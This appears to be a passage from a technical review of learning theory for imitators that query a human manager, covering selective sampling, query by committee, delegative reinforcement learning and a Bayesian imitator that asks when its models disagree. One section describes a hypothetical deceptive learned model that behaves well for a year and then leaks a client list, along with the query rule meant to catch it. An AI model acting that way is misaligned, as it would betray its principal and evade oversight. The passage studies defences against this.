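Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009) study yes-or-no decisions in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*. Each input is a unit vector $x_t$ in $d$ dimensions, and its label $Y_t$ is $+1$ for yes or $-1$ for no. They assume that the expected label is $u^\top x_t$, where $u$ is a fixed unit vector that the learner doesn't know. If $u^\top x_t=0.4$, the manager says yes with probability 0.7. The absolute value of $u^\top x_t$, called the margin, measures how far her decision is from a coin flip.

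Their algorithm, BBQ (Bound on Bias Query), estimates $u$ by a form of least squares from the rounds in which it asked. To decide whether to ask again, it computes

$$r_t = x_t^\top A_t^{-1}x_t, \qquad A_t = I+\sum_{s<t,\ s\text{ queried}} x_s x_s^\top + x_t x_t^\top,$$

and queries if $r_t > t^{-\kappa}$, where the designer sets $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The quantity $r_t$ is large if the learner has asked about few similar inputs, and it bounds both the bias and the variance of the current estimate.

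In a simple case, messages fall into $d$ kinds whose vectors are at right angles to each other. If BBQ has asked about the current kind $n$ times, then $r_t = 1/(n+2)$. With $\kappa=1/2$, the threshold at round 10,000 is 0.01, so BBQ asks the manager whenever it has asked about this kind fewer than 98 times. The manager's answers don't affect $r_t$, so BBQ asks about unfamiliar kinds of message whether or not she has been consistent so far.

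Regret here means the expected number of extra mistakes compared with a predictor that knows $u$ and always gives the more likely answer. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds with $N_T$ queries,

$$R_T \le \min_{0<\varepsilon<1}\left(\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + (2+e)\lceil 1/\kappa\rceil!\left(\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{1/\kappa} + \Big(1+\frac{2}{e}\Big)\frac{8d}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\Big(1+\frac{N_T}{d}\Big)\right),$$

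and that $N_T$ is at most of order $d\,T^{\kappa}\ln T$. In the regret bound, $T_\varepsilon$ is the number of rounds with a margin below $\varepsilon$. A wrong guess in such a round adds less than $\varepsilon$ to the regret, because even the ideal predictor would often be wrong there.

For example, suppose there are ten dimensions, $\kappa=1/2$ and a million messages. Suppose also that every margin is at least 0.5, so the manager gives her more likely answer at least 75% of the time. The theorem and its proof then give upper bounds of about 91,000 queries and a regret of about 15,000, or 1.5% of the number of messages. BBQ may do much better in practice.

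The simpler strategy of asking about everything at the start and then stopping fails with adversarial inputs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that the adversary can send uninformative messages until the learner stops asking.

A second version of the algorithm, Parametric BBQ, comes close to a KWIK guarantee. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the algorithm's estimate of $u^\top x_t$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in every round in which it doesn't ask. It makes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ queries, apart from logarithmic factors, one of which grows slowly with the number of rounds. With ten dimensions and an accuracy of 0.1, $d/\varepsilon^2$ is around 1,000, compared with ten million for the earlier KWIK algorithm. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that any learner needs at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$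 queries.

But part of the improvement comes from assuming a weaker adversary. The KWIK bound holds even if each input depends on what the learner did before, while the bound for Parametric BBQ requires the inputs to be fixed in advance. The Parametric BBQ bound therefore doesn't cover a client who writes back because of the program's last reply.

In a test on 10,000 random two-dimensional inputs, the largest error of Parametric BBQ stayed below $\varepsilon$, as the theorem predicts. The errors were far smaller than the algorithm's estimate of its uncertainty, so it queried more often than necessary. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used a less cautious query rule in their remaining tests.

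### General classes of models

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) extends selective sampling to more than two actions and to any class $\mathcal F$ of functions that score the actions. Its algorithm, SAGE, uses a regression procedure that refits a model $f_t$ after each answer. The procedure's predictions are worse than those of the best model in hindsight by at most $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal F;T)$, which is of order $\log|\mathcal F|$ for a finite class.

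For each input, SAGE considers all the models that stay close to its earlier fits on the inputs it asked about. It then finds the largest difference between any of these models and $f_t$ on the new input. If a difference of that size could change which action comes out on top, SAGE asks, and otherwise it trusts its own choice. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \lesssim \inf_\varepsilon\left\{\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal F;T)}{\varepsilon}\right\}, \qquad N_T \lesssim \inf_\varepsilon\left\{T_\varepsilon + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal F;T)\cdot \mathfrak E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

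The margin is now the gap between the probabilities of the demonstrator's two most likely actions. The eluder dimension $\mathfrak E$ is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, some model almost matches the truth on all the earlier inputs but differs from it by more than $\varepsilon$ on that one. It is of order $d$ for linear models and at most $|\mathcal F|-1$ for a finite class.

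As in the noise-free case, the number of mistakes depends on the logarithm of the class size (like a majority vote), while the number of queries can grow with the class size itself (like enumeration). For 1,001 models and margins of at least 0.4, the regret is of order 17, but the bound on queries is of order 43,000.

Sekhari and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They construct a class of $\sqrt T$ models for which any learner that makes fewer than $\sqrt T$ queries has regret of at least $\sqrt T$ in some case. If the inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, a smaller quantity, the disagreement coefficient, can replace the eluder dimension.

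In these theorems, the adversary can send any messages, but it can't control how the manager answers them. Her answers must be random draws from the probabilities that one fixed model $f^*$ in $\mathcal F$ gives. If her habits change over time, or if no model in the class describes them, the bounds don't apply. An earlier selective-sampling algorithm, from 2006, needs no assumption about the labels, but according to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, it has no proven bound on the number of queries.

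The adversary can also send only messages on which the manager is almost equally divided. $T_\varepsilon$ then stays large unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and SAGE's query bound can exceed the number of messages. BBQ's query bound holds however divided she is, because her answers don't affect whether it asks.

### From prediction to imitation

For imitation, Sekhari and colleagues consider $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in which every action affects the next state. Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, applies SAGE's query rule separately at each step of the episode. It competes with a policy $\pi^*$ that always takes the demonstrator's most likely action. Its regret is the reward that $\pi^*$ would have earned minus the reward that RAVIOLI earned, and without constants and logarithmic factors,

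$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \lesssim \inf_\varepsilon\left\{H\sum_{h=1}^H T_{\varepsilon,h} + \frac{H}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^H \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal F_h;T)\right\}.$$

The query bound is the same except that the eluder dimension multiplies each term of the second sum. Both bounds hold even if an adversary picks each next state after seeing the learner's action.

$T_{\varepsilon,h}$ counts the episodes in which $\pi^*$ itself would have reached a state with a small margin at step $h$. If the learner reaches a state where the demonstrator would be unsure what to do, the episode doesn't count unless $\pi^*$ would also have reached such a state at the same step. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who can be confident in familiar traffic but probably not in an emergency she has rarely faced.

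They also prove that asking can be essential when the demonstrator is noisy. In one problem, a learner that only watches noisy demonstrations needs on the order of $2^H$ of them, or about a billion for $H = 30$ steps. This is consistent with the more favourable results of Foster and colleagues on behaviour cloning, where the expert was deterministic. The learner here also has a harder goal than copying a noisy demonstrator, because it has to perform as well as $\pi^*$, which doesn't include her noise.

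That goal isn't always the right one for an imitator. If the manager declines 70% of a certain kind of request, $\pi^*$ declines all of them. This is an improvement if the other 30% were slips, but not if she was deliberately giving some people a chance.

In a variant of SAGE, the demonstrator says only whether the learner's choice matches hers, instead of supplying the right action herself, as when a user approves or rejects a proposed reply. The regret bound is then worse and can also depend on the eluder dimension. If she judges two proposals per query, the regret bound no longer depends on that dimension.

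Sekhari and colleagues found that RAVIOLI performed as well as methods that query at every step, with far fewer queries, on a standard control task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Both this task and the setting the theory covers consist of episodes that start afresh, unlike the manager's mail.

### One disastrous mistake

A KWIK learner must, with high probability, never make an inaccurate prediction, whereas selective sampling limits only the total regret. Li and colleagues note that the selective samplers of their time therefore couldn't serve as KWIK algorithms without changes. In the example with a million messages, BBQ's bound allows a regret of about 15,000. One of the mistakes could be a reply that loses the firm its largest client, and the bound would still hold because it counts that reply the same as a misfiled newsletter.

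Some selective samplers protect an imitator better than their regret bounds suggest. In the proof for SAGE with two actions, all the regret comes from rounds in which the learner asks, because it has to commit to a prediction before it sees the answer. In the other rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it chooses the demonstrator's most likely action. If the manager's reply took effect whenever SAGE asked, the regret from those rounds would disappear. RAVIOLI acts first and asks afterwards, but it could ask first, because its query rule doesn't depend on what happens after the action.

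KWIK's protection also weakens if the manager's answers are noisy, because each prediction may be off by $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the imitator picks its replies at random according to its estimated probabilities, it can give a 1% chance to a reply that the manager would never send. Over 10,000 messages, it could send about 100 such replies without violating the guarantee. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 reduces the expected number to one, but raises the bound for a single kind of request to 184 million queries at 95% confidence.

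## What does a guarantee averaged over a prior say about one person?

Bounds that hold for every input sequence are large because they have to cover the manager who is hardest to learn, however unlikely she is. Bounds on the average over managers drawn from a prior can be much smaller. Many proofs of these average bounds use the fact that the designer has limited uncertainty about which model describes the manager. Each informative answer reduces that uncertainty, so only a limited number of answers can be informative.

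### A budget of information

The $\ln(1/w)$ bound on the total error of a Bayesian learner that sees every answer has a short proof. The learner predicts with the posterior-weighted mixture of its models, so it assigns a sequence of answers $x_{1:n}$ the probability $\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n})$. This sum includes the term $w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ for the true model $\mu$, so $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n})$.

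The error at step $t$, written $d_t$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the mixture's prediction from the true model's. It is the expected value of $\ln\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$. Adding these logarithms multiplies the ratios inside them, and the step-by-step probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole sequence. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^n d_t\right] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

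The right side doesn't depend on $n$, so the bound covers a run of any length. Lattimore and colleagues credit this result to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1978. Weighting each model's bound by its prior probability gives

$$\sum_\mu w_\mu\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t} d_t\right] \le \sum_\mu w_\mu \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

and the right side is now the entropy of the prior, a standard measure of how uncertain the designer is.

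In the first example of this report, the accommodating, even-handed and guarded models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their bounds are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, and the average using those weights is 0.90. If a million models are equally likely, each has a bound of 13.8, so the average is also 13.8.

The entropy of the prior can also limit how often an imitator queries when it doesn't see every answer. If each query is expected to yield at least $g$ units of information about which model is true, the expected number of queries is at most the entropy divided by $g$. This expectation is also an average over the prior.

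A limit on informative queries doesn't by itself limit errors. Suppose the manager has one spending limit for equipment and another for travel, and the learner can make up the amounts it asks about. It could ask only about equipment, gain a full bit of information per question by halving the range of possible limits each time, and still know nothing about the travel limit.

### Query by committee

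Query by committee, an algorithm by Freund and colleagues, avoids this problem because it asks only about inputs that actually arrive. For each input, it draws two rules at random from the prior, restricted to rules that fit every answer so far, and asks about the input if the two rules disagree.

Once the two rules have agreed on enough messages in a row, the algorithm stops asking. From then on it labels each message with a randomly chosen rule that fits the answers.

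If a message splits the remaining rules into two groups with shares $F$ and $1-F$ of the weight, the two rules disagree with probability $2F(1-F)$. So the algorithm is most likely to ask when the split is nearly even, which is also when the answer is most informative.

Besides a random rule and random messages, the analysis assumes that the learner knows the prior and that the manager's answers contain no noise. In an earlier paper, *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues call the assumption of a realizable and noiseless rule their "main unrealistic assumption".

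The proof compares two rates. The labels of $m$ random messages contain at most about $(d+1)\log_2(em/d)$ bits of information about the rule, where $d$ is the VC dimension. If each query yields at least $g$ bits on average, the number of queries can grow only as the logarithm of $m$, so the gaps between queries get longer and longer. With probability above $1-\delta$, the algorithm makes fewer than

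$$n_0 = \frac{10(d+1)}{g}\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

queries and ends with an error rate below $\varepsilon$. Here $m_0$, the limit on the number of messages it examines, grows roughly as $d/(g\varepsilon)$. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the number of messages but adds only a fixed number of queries.

For a single spending limit with a uniform prior over a range, and uniformly distributed invoices, each query yields about 0.84 bits of information. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem bounds the number of queries at about 490 among up to 9.5 million invoices. For the same class of limits, an adversary who controls the invoices can force an unlimited number of queries.

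A particular manager can lose her protection at the last step of the proof. A long run without queries shows that two rules drawn from the posterior rarely disagree. The proof then concludes that the learner rarely disagrees with the manager, because her rule is also a draw from that posterior. This conclusion doesn't follow if she is a fixed person whose rule the prior makes improbable. If 99.99% of the posterior weight is on "approve" and she would decline, the two drawn rules will almost certainly agree on the wrong answer.

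The same step is central to the analysis of posterior sampling, a method for learning to earn rewards in an unknown environment. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one environment from its posterior and acts as if it were the real one. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) bounds the learner's expected regret using the fact that, given the history so far, the real environment and the sampled one have the same distribution.

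### An adviser and irreversible traps

Both of these analyses concern learners that can recover from mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), however, allows for traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward a learner can earn. A learner can't always avoid traps by itself, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem shows, so Kosoy lets it delegate any step to an adviser, who acts in its place.

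This learner tries to earn reward, unlike an imitator, and uses the adviser mainly to find out what is safe. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state she must take a best long-term action with probability above $\epsilon$. She can otherwise act badly most of the time.

The learner starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. It draws one from its posterior, follows the best policy under it for $T$ steps, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the adviser. After each step it updates the posterior and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, because otherwise even a very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate.

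A uniform prior over $N$ hypotheses has entropy $\ln N$, which limits the total information that delegations can yield on average. Kosoy shows that each delegation yields information of at least order $\eta\epsilon$, so the average number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. For ten hypotheses with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 2,300, ignoring constants.

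The main theorem bounds $\frac1N\sum_k \mathrm{Reg}_k$, the average regret under a uniform prior, where $\mathrm{Reg}_k$ is the regret if hypothesis $k$ is true. Kosoy calls this a "Bayesian regret bound". The theorem also bounds the number of delegations, averaged in the same way.

Kosoy points out that the theorem also implies a worst-case bound, at the cost of another factor of $N$. A corollary states it for every hypothesis, with $\eta$ and $T$ chosen to suit:

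$$\mathrm{Reg}_k \le C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\frac1\epsilon+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar{\mathfrak t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ measures how bad a recoverable error is, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the learner. Regret is on a scale from 0 to 1.

The bound shrinks as the horizon grows, and the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon. But even if the constant $C$ were 1, with ten hypotheses, ten actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound would stay at or above 1, and so rule out nothing, until the horizon exceeded about 46 million rounds.

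An average can also hide a high risk in a particular case. With threshold $\eta$, the average probability that the learner discards the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 9% in the example with ten hypotheses. In principle, all of this risk could fall on one hypothesis, and the learner could then discard it with probability as high as 90% when it is true.

### From the average to one person

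The factor of $N$ comes from Markov's inequality. A quantity that is never negative and has average $B$ exceeds $c$ with probability at most $B/c$. Managers with an expected cost above $c$ therefore have a total prior weight of at most $B/c$. For example, managers with an expected cost above $10B$ have at most a tenth of the weight. A single manager with weight $w$ has an expected cost of at most $B/w$, which is $NB$ under Kosoy's uniform prior, where $w = 1/N$.

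This only works if regret can't be negative. Kosoy's regret can't be, because it is measured against the optimal policy, and no learner can do better than that. If regret were measured against an ordinary manager's own performance, the learner might outperform some managers, and those gains could cancel out large losses with others in the average.

A guarantee averaged over a prior gives no bound for a manager with prior weight zero. Under a continuous prior, this applies to every manager. For example, if the prior over spending limits is uniform on a range of real numbers, each exact limit has probability zero. One can still bound the average over a group of managers with positive total weight, such as those with limits between £500 and £510. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) notes that a regret bound for every environment implies an equal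 bound on the average, but that the converse is only partial and requires an environment with non-zero prior probability.

As in the example of the thousand requests, dividing by $w$ can give a needlessly weak bound. Lattimore and colleagues use this division to bound the total information that a Bayesian learner expects to gain, step by step, over a run. With $K$ equally likely models, dividing the average by the true model's weight gives $K\ln K$, which is 13.8 million for a million models. A direct proof gives $6\ln^2 K+14\ln K+8$, which is about 1,350.

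In other problems, dividing the average bound by the prior probability gives a nearly exact bound. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study the simplest form of posterior sampling, where the learner repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average rewards. They consider two actions and two models, and give the true model a small prior probability $p$. Dividing the best known average bound by $p$ gives a regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln(1/p)/p}$ after $T$ rounds. They prove that the regret can reach order $\sqrt{T/p}$, so the bound is too large only by a logarithmic factor. Some improbable humans therefore do fare badly, and they also fare badly in the number of queries they have to answer.

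Liu and Li also point out that the definition of average regret essentially assumes the prior is correct. If a designer puts all the prior weight on one model, the entropy and the average regret are both zero. An imitator with this prior would never need to ask anything, and its average guarantee would be perfect, but the guarantee would be worthless for a manager who follows a different policy.

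### From the prior to a real population

A company that sells the program to many managers may care about its average performance across customers, which depends on how common each kind of manager really is. Let $p(\pi)$ be the true frequency of managers with policy $\pi$ and $L(\pi)$ their expected cost. Then

$$\sum_\pi p(\pi)L(\pi) = \sum_\pi \frac{p(\pi)}{w(\pi)}\,w(\pi)L(\pi) \le M\,B, \qquad M = \max_\pi \frac{p(\pi)}{w(\pi)}.$$

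A change of measure converts a failure rate averaged over the designer's prior into a bound on the failure rate among real customers. Suppose the average is one in a million. If no kind of manager is more than $M = 1{,}000$ times as common among real customers as the designer assumed, the failure rate among them is at most one in a thousand. If a kind of manager exists but has prior weight zero, $M$ is infinite and there is no bound.

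The bound for one person is the special case where she is the whole population. Her true frequency is 1 and her assumed frequency is $w$, so $M = 1/w$.

Freund and colleagues prove a result of this kind for query by committee. If no event is more than $\lambda$ times as likely under the true prior as under the one the algorithm uses, the number of messages it must examine grows by a factor of about $\lambda^2$, but the number of queries grows only with $\log\lambda$. For the spending limit with $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the bound on queries rises from about 490 to about 840, while the bound on invoices rises from 9.5 million to about 33 trillion. The proof is only a sketch and doesn't cover how the wrong prior affects $\delta$, which a change of measure could also multiply by up to $\lambda$.

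If $M$ isn't bounded, a longer run may not help. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe options, which pay 1/2 on average, and risky ones, which are equally likely to pay 3/4 or 1/4. The designer's prior gives the 3/4 payoff such a low probability that posterior sampling will probably never try a risky option in $T$ rounds. When a risky option does pay 3/4, the learner therefore loses about 1/4 in every round. In this example $M$ is at least of order $T$, so it grows as the run gets longer.

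It is also hard to check that $M$ is small. Suppose the designer gives a certain kind of manager a weight of one in a billion, when the true frequency is one in a million. $M$ is then at least 1,000, but a survey of 10,000 managers would probably include none of that kind.

A designer who is unsure between two priors can limit the damage by mixing them. If the mixture gives the second prior 1% weight and the second prior is exactly right, $M$ is at most 100.

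### The least favourable prior

An average-case result can lead to a worst-case guarantee if it holds for every prior, and not only for the one the designer happened to choose. This follows from a theorem about games. Suppose one player chooses a learning algorithm $A$ and an opponent chooses the manager. If there are finitely many possible managers, then

$$\min_A \max_{\pi}\, L(A,\pi) = \max_{w}\min_A \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,L(A,\pi).$$

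The left side is the lowest worst-case cost that any algorithm can achieve. On the right, the opponent first chooses a prior, and the designer then picks the best algorithm for that prior. A prior that maximises the resulting cost is called least favourable. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) derives this equality for regret from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Applying it to an imitator requires a single cost that combines errors and queries.

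For example, suppose a single request arrives, and the manager considers it either safe or unsafe. A wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a query has a loss of 0.2. Always asking has a loss of 0.2 whichever view the manager holds, and no strategy has a lower worst-case loss. Granting or refusing at random, for instance, has an expected loss of 0.5.

Suppose the designer assigns probability $s$ to the manager considering the request safe. The average loss is $1-s$ for granting, $s$ for refusing, and 0.2 for asking. The best average loss is the smallest of these three numbers, which is never more than 0.2 and equals 0.2 for every $s$ between 0.2 and 0.8. The two sides of the equation therefore agree, and every prior in that range is least favourable. With $s = 0.99$, the best strategy is to grant the request without asking. Its average loss is only 0.01, but the loss for a manager who objects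 is 1.

Theorists use this equality to prove that algorithms with worst-case guarantees exist. According to *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), the two values agree under mild technical conditions, and finding a good algorithm for each prior is sometimes easier than finding one algorithm for every case. For example, the average regret bound of Osband and colleagues holds for any prior if the learner uses that same prior. Where the minimax theorem applies, some algorithm must therefore meet the same bound in the worst case. The proof doesn't construct that algorithm, which need not be posterior sampling with the designer's own prior.

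The equality can also hold for infinite classes. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses theorems Abraham Wald published in 1950 to show that a least favourable prior exists when the unknown quantity can take any value in a bounded interval. For sequential decision problems, *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves open whether the two values agree for some common families of priors over continuous parameters.

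A designer could try to get worst-case protection by finding the least favourable prior and using the best algorithm for it. This prior depends on the costs and the model class, and needn't resemble anyone's beliefs about real managers. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* warns that an algorithm that is optimal for this prior may still fail to protect every manager. In the example with one request, $s = 0.8$ is a least favourable prior, and asking and granting both have an average cost of 0.2, the lowest possible. Asking costs every manager 0.2, whereas granting costs a manager who agrees nothing and a manager who objects 1.

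## What has been proved about a Bayesian imitator that asks when its models disagree?

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, uses a prior but doesn't average the guarantee over it. Its theorems allow the manager's replies to be random and to depend on everything that has happened so far. Cohen and colleagues describe these as the first formal results for an imitator in an environment that doesn't restart.

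### The algorithm

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It computes the posterior, counting only replies that the manager chose herself.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it.
3. It gives each reply the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
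4. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the leftover probability, the imitator queries the manager, and her reply takes effect.

If $\Pi^\alpha$ is the set of kept models, the probability that the imitator sends reply $a$ on its own and the probability that it queries are

$$\pi^i(a \text{ alone}) = \min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}), \qquad \theta_q = 1-\sum_a \min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

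In the example with three models of the manager, the weights after two refusals were 0.50 for the guarded model, 0.46 for the even-handed one and 0.04 for the accommodating one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the imitator drops the accommodating model, because 0.04 is less than a tenth of the total. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps all three.

| Threshold | Declines alone | Accepts alone | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
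| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

An ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the three models by weight and accept about 31% of the time. If the manager is guarded, she accepts only 10% of the time. As long as the true model is among those kept, the minimum rule ensures that the imitator is never more likely than she is to send a given reply on its own, so it never sends a reply that she would never send. A KWIK learner doesn't have this protection, because its estimates can be off by $\varepsilon$ in either direction.

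The rule also affects when the imitator asks. Suppose one model in the class copies the manager perfectly for a year and then forwards the client list to a stranger. The earlier mail cannot distinguish it from the true model. But when it would forward the list, the two models disagree, the lowest probability they assign to forwarding it is zero, and the imitator asks. A post announcing the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presents this as a defence against "mesa-optimizers", learned models that pursue their own goals and might behave well until they can do harm. In the discussion below the post, Cohen explains that queries become infrequent but remain well timed, because a harmful model that waits a long time causes no queries while it waits.

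### What the threshold does

This defence works only if the imitator keeps the true model, which depends on the threshold $\alpha$. In the example of the thousand requests, the imitator keeps every rare rule when $\alpha = 0.000001$. For each request, one rare rule gives "grant" a probability of zero and the other rules give "refuse" a probability of zero, so both minimums are zero and the imitator always asks. When $\alpha = 0.0001$, it keeps only the rule that every request is safe, so there is no disagreement and it never asks. Without queries the posterior never changes, so the rare rules never return.

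Almost all of the change from always asking to never asking happens at $\alpha = 0.00001$, the weight of a rare rule. A designer who misjudges that weight by a factor of ten gets either full protection or none.

A commenter on the post gives a similar example with ten billion equally likely models that all agree until one critical moment. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the imitator keeps only the first 10,000, because the next model's weight is less than a ten-thousandth of the combined weight. The order among equally likely models is arbitrary, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being kept. If $\alpha$ is below one in ten billion, the imitator keeps them all and asks for help at the critical moment.

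In general, the imitator keeps at most $1/\alpha$ models. This limit is important in the proofs and shows how much computation a small $\alpha$ might require.

### The five theorems

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true manager's policy, let $|\mathcal A|$ be the number of possible replies, and let

$$S = |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

All five theorems assume that she is in the model class. The table lists what each one limits and what else it requires.

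| Theorem | Quantity | Upper bound | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected sum of cubed query probabilities, over an infinite run | $S$ | None |
| 2 | Probability that the imitator ever drops the true model | $\alpha/w$ | None |
| 3 | Expected sum of cubed gaps between the imitator's probabilities and the manager's | $S/(1-\alpha/w)$ | True model always kept, $\alpha<w$ |
| 4 | Divergence between the histories that the imitator and the manager would produce in $t$ steps | $\dfrac{S^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}-\ln(1-\alpha/w)$ | As for Theorem 3, and fairness |
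| 5 | Probability of a bad event within $t$ steps under the imitator | Falls towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the manager | True model always kept, fairness |

Fairness means that the environment and the manager respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. None of the bounds contains a margin term like the one in the bounds of Sekhari and colleagues. A manager who is evenly divided between replies causes no special difficulty, because the imitator tries to match her probabilities and doesn't need to know which reply is most likely.

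### How often it asks

The proof of Theorem 1 begins with a learner that sees every outcome. Cohen and colleagues consider the mixture of the $n$ highest-ranked models, weighted by their posteriors. They show that the expected sum of this mixture's squared errors over an infinite run is at most $6/w+3$.

The next step bounds the errors of individual models. Adding the $n$th model turns the mixture of the top $n-1$ models into the mixture of the top $n$. If both mixtures are close to the truth and this model makes up more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the second, then it must also be close to the truth, though its squared error can be larger than theirs by a factor of order $1/\alpha^2$. Summing over at most $1/\alpha$ models gives another factor of $1/\alpha$, so the bound contains $\alpha^{-3}$. The factor $|\mathcal A|$ comes from adding up the gaps for the different replies.

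This bounds the sum of squared disagreements for a learner that sees every outcome. The imitator sees the manager's reply only when it queries, which happens with probability $\theta_q$. Each squared disagreement $\theta_q^2$ therefore counts only with probability $\theta_q$, so the proof bounds the sum of $\theta_q^3$ instead.

A designer will usually care more about the number of queries than about a sum of cubes. Let $\bar q$ be the average expected query probability over the first $T$ steps. The average of the cubes is at least the cube of the average, so $T\bar q^3\le S$. Multiplying $\bar q \le (S/T)^{1/3}$ by $T$ gives

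$$\mathbb{E}[\text{queries in } T \text{ steps}] \le S^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

If a run is a thousand times longer, the bound on the number of queries is a hundred times higher, so the permitted query rate is ten times lower. The full derivation gives the bound's growth as $t^{2/3}$, although an outline of a later proof in the paper gives it as $t^2$.

Theorem 1 therefore doesn't imply that the imitator ever stops asking. For example, if the query probability at step $t$ were $t^{-0.4}$, the sum of the cubed probabilities would stay below 5.6, but the expected number of queries would be about 6,600 in a million steps and 420,000 in a billion. A KWIK learner, by contrast, has a fixed limit on its abstentions.

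The bound is useful only once $T$ exceeds $S$, because until then it allows a query at every step. In the example with three models, suppose the manager is guarded, so $w = 0.1$, and the designer sets $\alpha = 0.001$. With two possible replies, $S$ is about 500 billion, so the bound becomes useful only after about 500 billion messages. Yet on average about 22 answers would reduce the even-handed model's weight to a thousandth of the guarded model's, and the accommodating model would usually be dropped sooner. The imitator would then keep only the guarded model and never ask again.

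Theorem 1 also holds if $\alpha$ is far too large. An imitator that drops every model but one makes no queries and satisfies the theorem, even if the remaining model is wrong.

### The chance of dropping the true model

Theorem 2 limits the chance of this happening. Its proof tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, $z_t = 1/w(\pi^d\mid h_{<t})$. An unlucky series of replies makes $z_t$ large. If $z_t$ stays below $1/\alpha$, the weight stays above $\alpha$, and the imitator keeps the true model.

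On steps without a query, $z_t$ doesn't change. After a query, it can rise or fall, but its expected value never increases. Suppose the manager is guarded and her model has its original weight of 0.1, so $z = 10$. The three models' average probability of a refusal, weighted by the prior, is 0.3.

- With probability 0.9 she declines. The weight of her model rises to $0.1\times0.9/0.3 = 0.3$, and $z$ falls to 3.33.
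- With probability 0.1 she accepts. The weight falls to $0.1\times0.1/0.7 = 0.014$, and $z$ rises to 70.

The expected value of $z$ after the query is $0.9\times3.33+0.1\times70 = 10$, exactly what it was before. The same cancellation happens in general. An unexpected reply raises $z$ by the ratio of the average prediction to the true probability, and the true probability is also how often that reply occurs. The two cancel, leaving

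$$\mathbb{E}[z_{t+1}] \le z_t\sum_a\sum_\pi w(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a\mid h_{<t}) = z_t.$$

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is never above its current value. An example is the money held by a gambler who plays only fair games and can't go into debt. If she starts with £10, her chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most 1%, because otherwise her expected money if she stopped there would exceed £10. In the same way, $z$ starts at $1/w$ and can't be negative, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $(1/w)/(1/\alpha) = \alpha/w$. For the guarded manager with $\alpha = 0.001$, this bound is also 1%.

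The bound holds over an infinite run, whatever messages arrive. The game is fair for every question, even if an adversary chooses which questions the manager faces.

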